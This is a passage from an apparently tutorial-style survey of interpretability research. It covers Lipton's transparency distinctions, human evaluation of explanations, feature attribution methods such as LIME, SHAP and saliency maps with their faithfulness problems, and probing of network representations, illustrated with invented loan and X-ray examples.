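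Lipton's "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" suggests that people ask for interpretability when a training objective leaves out something they care about. A company that trains a hiring model to predict productivity also wants its decisions to be ethical and legal, but it can't easily express ethics as a number to optimise. Looking at how the model decides is a way to check for what the objective omitted.

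Lipton then distinguishes three meanings of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through a whole prediction in a reasonable time, which is close to what Zerilli calls fathomable. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand its training procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that training will reach a unique solution. He treats post hoc explanations separately because they can be useful without showing how the model works.

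A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. The hospital's hypothetical formula with 5,000 terms is decomposable if every term is a familiar diagnosis or drug, but it is not simulatable, because nobody could hold it in mind. The XOR network in the first section is simulatable, since a reader can work through it with a calculator, but it lacks algorithmic transparency, because training from different random weights can produce different solutions. The network whose hidden unit mixed previous admissions, blood sodium and distance from home is also simulatable but not decomposable.

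Barredo Arrieta and colleagues adopted Lipton's three terms but arranged them as levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. The small networks above are counterexamples if the terms keep Lipton's meanings. To keep the hierarchy, they would have to define simulatability more strictly, so that a person must understand a model's parts as well as calculate with them.

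Lipton also doubts that linear models are always easier to interpret than deep networks. Very large linear models, rule lists and decision trees can be less transparent than a compact network. Even a small linear model's weights can mislead. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on the model's other inputs. The invented figures below show how this can happen among 2,000 people.

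| | Flu cases among vaccinated people | Flu cases among unvaccinated people |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Younger people | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Everyone | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

Vaccination halves the risk of flu in each age group. But older people are at greater risk and more of them are vaccinated, so vaccinated people as a whole get flu more often. A linear model whose only input is vaccination status adds 2.6 percentage points to the predicted risk for vaccinated people. If age group is also an input, the model subtracts 5.5 points instead. Both weights are easy to read and describe the data correctly, but someone who took the first for the effect of the vaccine would draw the dangerous conclusion that it raises the risk of flu.

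Human decision-making is not transparent in any of Lipton's three senses. Nobody can trace how a doctor's brain reaches a decision, but the doctor can give reasons for it afterwards. Someone who says that human decisions are interpretable and network decisions are not may therefore be judging people by their post hoc explanations and networks by the stricter standard of transparency.

### Testing explanations on people

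If "interpretable" has several meanings, researchers need to say how they would know whether a method has succeeded. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed three levels of evaluation, which Gilpin and colleagues summarise. The bank could apply them to its explanations as follows:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation tests real users on the real task. Loan officers would review actual applications with and without explanations, and the bank would compare how many wrongful refusals they caught.
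- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses people but simplifies the task. Volunteers might read an explanation of one refusal and then predict the network's decision on a similar made-up application.
- *Functionally grounded* evaluation uses no people. The bank might measure how often a decision tree agrees with the network, or count the tree's branches.

Guidotti and colleagues report that researchers usually estimate the complexity of an explanation from its size, such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules. This is easier than testing explanations on people, but it assumes that people understand smaller explanations better. A study of loan officers would be needed to show whether a tree with 10 branches helps them find more mistakes than one with 50. Guidotti and colleagues found no work with real experiments on how long people take to understand an explanation, and only a few works that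 considered users' expertise. They concluded that "there is no agreement on what an explanation is". Their summary of methods records whether each work provides examples, code and data, but it has no entry for tests on people.

Belinkov and Glass found the same weakness in language research. Researchers often judged a visualisation by showing a few examples of it. In one of the few exceptions, people compared two methods for grouping the words of a sentence and said which seemed more accurate or which they trusted more.

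Later researchers measured how common such tests are. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2023) examined more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods at major AI conferences. About one in three supported their method only with anecdotal evidence, such as a few selected examples, and about one in five tested it with users. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reported a far lower share in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They began with 18,254 papers whose keywords concerned explainability or interpretability. Of these, 253 used terms that suggested human involvement in an evaluation, and 128 (0.7% of the total) had carried out some kind of human study.

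The two shares are not directly comparable. Nauta and colleagues looked only at papers that proposed a method, so every paper could have included a user test. Suh and colleagues counted a much broader literature, in which some papers may have had no explanation of their own to test, and a search for particular terms can miss human studies that use other words. One in five is probably the better estimate of how often researchers who propose a method test it on users.

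More user studies would solve only part of the problem, because people can prefer a bad explanation. Gilpin and colleagues cite a warning by Bernease Herman that human evaluations favour simple descriptions, so researchers who rely on these evaluations may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. Suppose the bank tested two explanations of its refusals, one listing only debt as the reason and the other also listing the applicant's postcode. Volunteers might prefer the first because it is shorter and more reasonable, even if the postcode was the deciding factor. Bad explanations are easier to detect when volunteers must predict the network's behaviour, because an explanation that omits the postcode will lead to wrong predictions whenever the postcode matters.

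Gilpin and colleagues conclude that it is unethical to simplify a description to increase trust if users cannot understand the limits of the simplification, and worse to design an explanation to hide undesirable features of a system. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues propose a less demanding definition, in which explainability means the details and reasons a model gives a certain audience to make its functioning clear or easy to understand. This definition does not explicitly require those reasons to be the ones that produced the decision. Guidotti and colleagues include such a requirement when they describe an explanation as both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to people.

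*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) builds on the criticisms by Lipton and by Doshi-Velez and Kim, but focuses more on research practice than on definitions. By then researchers had found technical faults in several popular methods and repaired or replaced many of those methods. The paper argues that researchers should also study what allowed the faults to arise, so that they do not repeat them in new methods.

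### From classifiers to language models

Most of the methods in the early surveys explain classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed set. Guidotti and colleagues define their four problems for such models. A loan decision fits the definition well because it is either an approval or a refusal. A chatbot that advises a loan officer, however, may write 200 tokens, each a separate prediction. A list of contributions for every token would give the officer 200 lists, none of which directly explains the advice as a whole.

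Surveys of language models therefore needed other divisions. In *Explainability for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) sorted methods by whether people train a model further for a particular task or give it instructions in a prompt. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) concentrated on the parts of a network. Researchers can start with the parts and try to find out what each one does, or start with a concept and look for the parts that represent it. The review describes the first approach as dividing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and then testing the descriptions. The work on sparse autoencoders and neuron labels in the previous section follows these steps.

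This was a change of emphasis from 2018, when Gilpin and colleagues found fewer methods for explaining representations than for explaining processing. They thought this was mainly because explanations of representations are difficult to evaluate. Many of the newer methods address representations directly, so that difficulty now affects a much larger part of the field.

Language models also made written explanations easier to get. Belinkov and Glass noted that researchers could train a network to explain its predictions, but only if people first wrote example explanations, which were hard to collect. A chatbot will give reasons for almost any answer on request. Gilpin and colleagues had already identified the problem with judging such reasons by how sensible they sound. A decision may have other causes even when the explanation sounds right, and if it sounds wrong, the fault may lie in the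 decision or only in the explanation. For example, a chatbot might recommend refusing a loan because of the applicant's postcode but write that her debts are too high for her income, which a loan officer would find reasonable.

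## Attributing a decision to its inputs, and testing whether the explanation is faithful

Feature attribution methods use a network's behaviour, not a chatbot's written explanation of its decision, to calculate how much each part of the input contributed to an output. But different methods often give different results for the same decision, and some have failed basic tests of whether their results depend on the network at all.

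### Four ways to explain one decision

*Gradient saliency* measures how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. A backward pass like the one used in training computes this. For a picture, the result is one number per pixel. These numbers can be displayed as an image called a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the output most.

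Gradients can mislead when a network is very confident. The slope of the logistic function is 0.25 when the output is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when it is 0.99. A pixel's score can therefore fall by a factor of 25 just because the rest of the picture made the network more certain. *Integrated gradients* reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over many steps from a baseline, such as a black picture, to the real input. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. *SmoothGrad* averages the gradients of noisy copies of the picture, which gives a cleaner map.

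*LIME* needs only the model's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain a decision about a document, LIME removes random words, runs thousands of these altered copies through the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs. The formula can use only a few words, and LIME chooses its weights to minimise the following sum over the copies:

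Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the model's output for copy z, g(z) is the formula's output, and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The weights in the formula are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one message, the most important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the training data. LIME can miss other kinds of reasons for a decision. If a network labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, LIME will not reveal this by hiding patches of the picture. LIME also uses a linear formula to approximate the model near the input, and no such formula will describe the model well if it is highly nonlinear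 even there.

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used them as the basis for a family of methods called SHAP. The Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the model's score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average change in the score when input i becomes known.

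Suppose a bank's network estimates the risk of default from income and postcode. For one applicant, the estimate is 0.30 with neither input known, 0.50 with only income, 0.40 with only postcode, and 0.80 with both. If income is added first, it raises the estimate by 0.20, and postcode then raises it by 0.30. If postcode is added first, it raises the estimate by 0.10, and income then raises it by 0.40. Averaging over the two orders, income's share is (0.20 + 0.40)/2 = 0.30 and postcode's is (0.30 + 0.10)/2 = 0.20. The shares sum to 0.50, the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.80.

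Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods whose scores add up in this way, only Shapley values satisfy certain conditions. One is that an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. LIME's scores generally do not satisfy all these conditions. Suppose LIME used the same four estimates, with a weight of 1 for the full application, 0.5 for each version with one input missing, and 0.25 for the version with neither. Income would receive 0.33 and postcode 0.23, and the fitted formula would give a risk of 0.78 for the full application instead of 0.80. Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make this kind of fitting return exact Shapley values, and called the resulting method Kernel SHAP.

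### Compared with whom?

Most networks cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP substitutes values from other applicants, called the baseline, and averages the network's outputs. The invented network below produces the four estimates above if 20% of applicants have a low income, half live in postcode A, and income does not depend on postcode.

| | Postcode A | Postcode B |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.80 | 0.20 |
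| Higher income | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The applicant has a low income and lives in postcode A. Using a different baseline changes the explanation of the network's decision about her, even though neither she nor the network has changed.

| Baseline | Baseline risk | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all applicants | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Someone with a higher income in postcode B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
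| Someone with a higher income in postcode A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Income is the main reason in the first row and postcode in the second. In the third row, postcode receives no attribution because the applicant and the person she is compared with live in the same area. Moving her to postcode B would still cut her estimated risk from 0.80 to 0.20, so a reader would be wrong to conclude from this row that the network ignores postcodes.

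A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. A program finds one by trying altered versions of the application and keeping the smallest change that reverses the decision. If the bank refuses anyone with a risk above 0.50, two simple counterfactuals are a higher income and an address in postcode B. Anyone can check them by running the network again. However, someone has to decide which one to give the applicant and how to compare the size of a pay rise with that of a house move.

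### Convincing explanations that are false

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, or how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge has no reason to question it.

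Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random nouns and verbs when the model is right, and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People who use it make better decisions, because they trust the model more when the highlighting looks sensible. But every explanation is false, because the highlighting is random. They conclude that neither people's opinion of an explanation nor their performance with it can show that it is faithful.

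### Saliency maps for networks that have learned nothing

One way to test faithfulness without human judges is to destroy what a network has learned and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures.

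Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map even when all the weights were random. A combination of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM failed in the same way. With integrated gradients, the positive and negative scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird remained visible because the method multiplies gradients by the input. Adebayo and colleagues also found that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures much like some of the saliency maps.

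The outline of a tumour would appear in such a map whether or not the network had learned anything about tumours, so a doctor who saw the outline might think the network had found the tumour when it had not.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing this test as a necessary condition for any explanation method, but passing doesn't show that a method is faithful. A program that displayed some of the network's weights as a pattern of dots would pass without explaining any decision. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that some saliency methods, those that learn which parts of a picture to hide, do pass the test. They also passed a second one, in which researchers delete the highlighted pixels from the training pictures and train a new network. The new network's accuracy fell steeply, as it should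 if those pixels mattered.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that people can deliberately build models for which both methods give misleading explanations. An auditor therefore cannot rely on either method if the company that built the model has reason to hide how the model makes decisions.

### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 usually applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of the same loan decision, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal and another in which it counted against refusal.

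Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and several based on gradients. One of their networks classified criminal defendants as high or low risk from seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, there were several defendants for whom the two rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated. The methods agreed even less on a network that sorted news articles by topic. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when they scored the same large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

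Some measures of agreement are less informative than they look. For the defendants, Krishna and colleagues compared each method's top five inputs out of seven. Any two such lists must share at least three inputs, so even methods that disagreed as much as possible would score 60%.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct. Suppose a linear model adds 0.1 to an applicant's risk for each late payment and 0.4 for each unpaid loan, and she has five late payments and one unpaid loan. The gradient ranks unpaid loans first, because another unpaid loan would raise her risk more than another late payment. Multiplying each gradient by its input ranks late payments first, because they added 0.5 to her risk and the loan added 0.4. The results of Krishna and colleagues fit this pattern. Gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradient times input, but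 the two groups disagreed with each other on the defendants.

People who use the methods may not know about such differences. When Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to researchers and data scientists, in 86% of the responses the participants described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to choose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree about them. The choice of method would then matter less, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

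### What an attribution cannot guarantee

An applicant may want to know whether her estimated risk would rise or fall if one of her inputs increased slightly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that, for a wide range of models, SHAP and integrated gradients cannot be guaranteed to answer this better than random guessing. The proof applies to every method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline. A linear method scores each input by itself if the model adds up the inputs' separate effects.

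If a network uses only income, completeness fixes the attribution as the applicant's risk minus the average risk. With a risk of 0.80 and an average of 0.30, income receives 0.50, whether the risk rises or falls as income increases near her own level. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this result to models with many inputs. For any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, they construct a model that has both by adjusting its outputs for people unlike her.

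The theorem assumes that the input varies continuously around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the range of possible models includes the piecewise linear functions used in the proof. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent these functions, but the theorem does not apply to linear models, which cannot. The result is a worst case because it requires a method to work for every model in the range, and training might rarely produce the models on which the method fails.

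Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions showed which way the output would move when an input changed, and whether that input affected the output at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

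Jacovi and Goldberg had already objected to proofs by counterexample, because an explanation approximates the model and so will always be wrong for some inputs. They wanted researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. The experiments on trained networks answer part of this objection.

SHAP can also be defended as a way to divide the gap between a score and a baseline among the inputs. The theorem shows that people should not use this division to decide what to change, but not that the division itself is wrong. For deciding what to change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the inputs and running the model again. They estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect with over 90% sensitivity whether a network responds to ten pixels of a watermark, assuming that its output cannot change too abruptly.

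### Newer tests and their own baselines

The common measures of faithfulness conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two. *Comprehensiveness* is how much the output drops when the inputs named in the explanation are removed, and it should be high for a faithful explanation. *Sufficiency* is how much the output drops when only those inputs remain, and it should be low.

Suppose a network starts from a risk of 0.10, adds 0.60 if income, savings or both are low, and adds 0.10 for a late payment. The network gives an applicant with all three problems a risk of 0.80. The table compares two one-word explanations of that score.

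| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "Income" | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| "Late payment" | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Removing income changes nothing, because low savings still add the 0.60. "Late payment" therefore scores better on comprehensiveness, and "income" scores better on sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that existing measures rank the same pair of explanations differently.

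Removing an input in these tests again means replacing it, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of replacement strongly affects how attribution methods rank. A picture with grey patches may also be unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network's response may reveal little about how it handles ordinary pictures. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes that the model's training prepared it for, such as hidden words.

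Other researchers build test cases where they know the right answer. *XAI-Units* (2025) explains that without a known answer, existing measures can usually only compare methods with each other, and it offers a set of small tests instead. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) adds that the right answer must describe the model, not the world. If a network has not learned that a symptom signals a disease, a faithful explanation assigns that symptom no importance. On another controlled benchmark, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found that no attribution method was best in all conditions.

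*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features from a sparse autoencoder and compared each feature's score with the effect of altering that feature's activity. The scores correlated modestly with the size of the effect (0.26 to 0.28) but not significantly with its direction, which an applicant needs to know when deciding what to change.

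Inputs that carry nearly the same information cause a further problem. One training run may produce a network that relies on salary, and the next an equally accurate network that relies on monthly spending, so a faithful ranking of the inputs by importance must change between them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves that in such cases a ranking that orders every pair of inputs cannot be both faithful and stable. A bank that retrains its network could therefore give the same applicant a different main reason for the same refusal, and both reasons could be correct.

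### Whether explanations help people notice errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided the problem of faithfulness by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model that used either two inputs or eight. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions.

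People who saw the two-input model's weights were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-input model's predictions followed theirs, even though doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's estimate was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see this weight corrected the estimate less than people who could not. The result held when 750 new participants repeated the task with lower prices.

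The explanation was complete and perfectly faithful, but it made a mistake harder to notice, probably because the extra information distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. When a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations of individual decisions. They noted that earlier studies had found benefits only where the AI was much better than people. In one of those studies, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. The explanations may have helped mainly by persuading people to agree with the AI, which would have done better alone.

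Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. But explanations didn't improve results significantly more than just showing how confident the AI was, even when human experts had written them. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, for example, an 8-percentage-point drop in people's accuracy when it is wrong cancels a 2-point rise when it is right.

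In a smaller pilot study, highlighting the evidence for both possible answers reduced this effect, presumably because it made people consider the alternative. The participants in these experiments were not specialists, and a doctor might recognise a bad reason that they would miss.

Explanations have helped people more in judging a whole model than in judging a single decision. Ribeiro and colleagues report that non-experts who used LIME could pick which of two classifiers would work better on new data, and could improve a poor one by choosing which words it should ignore. A word like "Posting" is a bad reason for classifying any message, so people can spot the problem from a few examples. But low income justifies refusing some loans and not others, and a loan officer cannot tell from the explanation which kind of case they are looking at.

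## Probing: what information a representation holds and whether the model uses it

Feature attribution explains a decision in terms of the input, such as pixels or words. A doctor or regulator may also want to know whether a network represents something that no single pixel shows, such as a patient's sex. Researchers test for this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract the information from the activations, but the network may not use it to make its decisions.

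### How a probe works

Let h(x) be the activations of one layer for input x, and let z be the property. Researchers freeze the network's weights, run it on many inputs for which they know z, and record h(x) each time. They then train a classifier g so that g(h(x)) predicts z, and test it on new inputs. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used probes of this form:

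g(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

Here W and b are the probe's own weights and biases, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities that sum to 1. If z has only two values, the probe is equivalent to a single logistic unit. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers because the probes measure a network at many points without changing it.

Suppose a network estimates from a chest X-ray whether there is fluid around the patient's lungs, and its last hidden layer has two units, with activations h₁ and h₂. Hospitals often use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to move, so the network might have learned to treat a portable picture as a sign of disease. To find out whether the layer records the type of machine, a researcher trains a probe on it and gets, with figures invented for this example, g(h) = σ(5h₁ − 5h₂), where σ is the logistic function.

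| Picture | Portable machine? | h₁ | h₂ | Probe's probability of "portable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.88 |
| 3 | No | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 4 | No | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.12 |

No threshold on either unit alone sorts the four pictures correctly, but a threshold on the difference between the units does. A real test would need many more pictures, including some that the probe had not seen in training.

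The result of a probe depends on several choices, beginning with the layer. Alain and Bengio put probes at successive points in ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and trained each probe to predict the category. The error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last point they measured. Later layers cannot add information about the photograph, but they can put it into a form that a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would let someone recognize the danger in time to escape. A probe therefore measures how easily a certain kind of classifier can extract a property, and a failed probe does not prove that the information is missing.

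Researchers also need a baseline. If 90% of X-rays come from fixed machines, a probe that always answers "fixed" is right 90% of the time. An untrained network can provide another baseline. In recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% as the pictures passed through layers with random weights. Someone who probed only the trained network might have credited all of that improvement to training.

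A larger probe can find information encoded in a more complicated way, but it may also succeed by learning the task itself.

### When the probe does the work

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to detect this. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They also created a *control task* by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. "Run" might always get tag 17, whether it was a noun or a verb. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

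| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also memorise most of the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo's activations are organised by part of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably make them more selective.

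Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe memorise.

This explanation points to a weakness in selectivity as a measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on parts of speech. That gap, its selectivity, was the smallest of the probes compared, although other tests had suggested the probe was the best. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain the information in a random task. The random tags depend on which word is present, and the activations usually record that, so high accuracy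 on the control task may reflect the representation as well as the probe. Low selectivity is a reason to distrust a result, but it does not show that the property is absent.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. A label with p = 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one with p = 0.88 costs 0.18 bits. In one version of the method, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without a probe, both of them train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to send the next block. They retrain after each block. With K possible labels and t₁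 labels in the first block, the total is:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(zᵢ | h(xᵢ))

The sum covers the labels after the first block, and each p comes from a probe trained only on the earlier blocks.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels of two kinds, and the first 100 take 100 bits to encode. If the probe learns quickly, the next 300 might take 0.5 bits each and the last 600 might take 0.2 bits each, for a total of 370 bits. If the labels are hard to learn, those figures might be 1 bit and 0.4 bits, for a total of 640. Both probes could reach the same accuracy after training on all 1,000 labels, but the one with the longer code needed more examples to get there.

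Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo comparison with this method. On the layer that represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on parts of speech (93.7%), but the code for the random tags was much longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. Across ten probe settings on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for parts of speech in all ten. Code length also distinguished trained layers from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. In a second experiment on parts of speech, a probe scored 97.8% on a trained layer, with a code of 192 kilobits, and 95.7% on a layer with random weights, with a code of 294 kilobits.

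A control is useful only if the probe can use the same shortcut on it as on the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers transplant them. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The paper therefore adds a control that shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, so they must have used something besides position. The average margin was 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

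### Decodable information that a network ignores

None of these controls can show whether a network uses the information a probe finds, because the probe never looks at what the rest of the network does with the activations. Suppose two networks share the hidden layer in the X-ray example but compute the risk of fluid differently:

Network A: risk = σ(4h₁ + 4h₂ − 3.6)

Network B: risk = σ(6h₁ + 2h₂ − 3.6)

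The probe gives identical results for both. A researcher can test whether the type of machine affects the predicted risk by removing that information and rerunning the rest of the network. Replacing both activations with their average removes the difference between them, so the probe can only output 0.5.

| Picture | Portable machine? | A, before and after removal | B before removal | B after removal |
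|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 3 | No | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 4 | No | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Network A uses only the sum of the activations, so removing the probed information doesn't change its output. Network B assigns a higher risk to pictures taken with portable machines, and removing the information eliminates that difference.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. For comparison, they separately removed the same number of random directions, because any damage to a representation can hurt performance. BERT predicted about 94% of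 words correctly before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as a person or place | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
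| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe identified the starts of phrases far more accurately than guessing would, yet BERT predicted words just as well after that information was removed. Removing part-of-speech information reduced its accuracy far more than removing 264 random directions from its representations. Across the six properties studied, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much the property mattered to BERT's predictions, though six cases are too few to rule out a connection.

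Removing grammatical relations reduced accuracy to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions reduced accuracy almost as much, which makes the result less convincing. In another version of the experiment, Elazar and colleagues had BERT predict hidden words, the task it was trained on, and both removals reduced accuracy to 4.67%. By their own rule, this second result is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

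Removal can also take away related information. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. Word-prediction accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the procedure had also removed other information.

A null result has several possible explanations. BERT might have used the starts of phrases in an earlier layer and no longer needed them, as Elazar and colleagues propose. The method also removes only what linear probes can find, and later layers may be able to read more complicated codes. And when a researcher removes one direction, the network may rely on another copy of the information, much as the neurons behind "an" compensated for one another. *Refit the Probe* (2026), subtitled "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test" (ablation means removal), criticizes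 this type of experiment. Retraining the probe after each removal, as Elazar and colleagues did, at least shows whether a linear copy remains.

### Concept vectors

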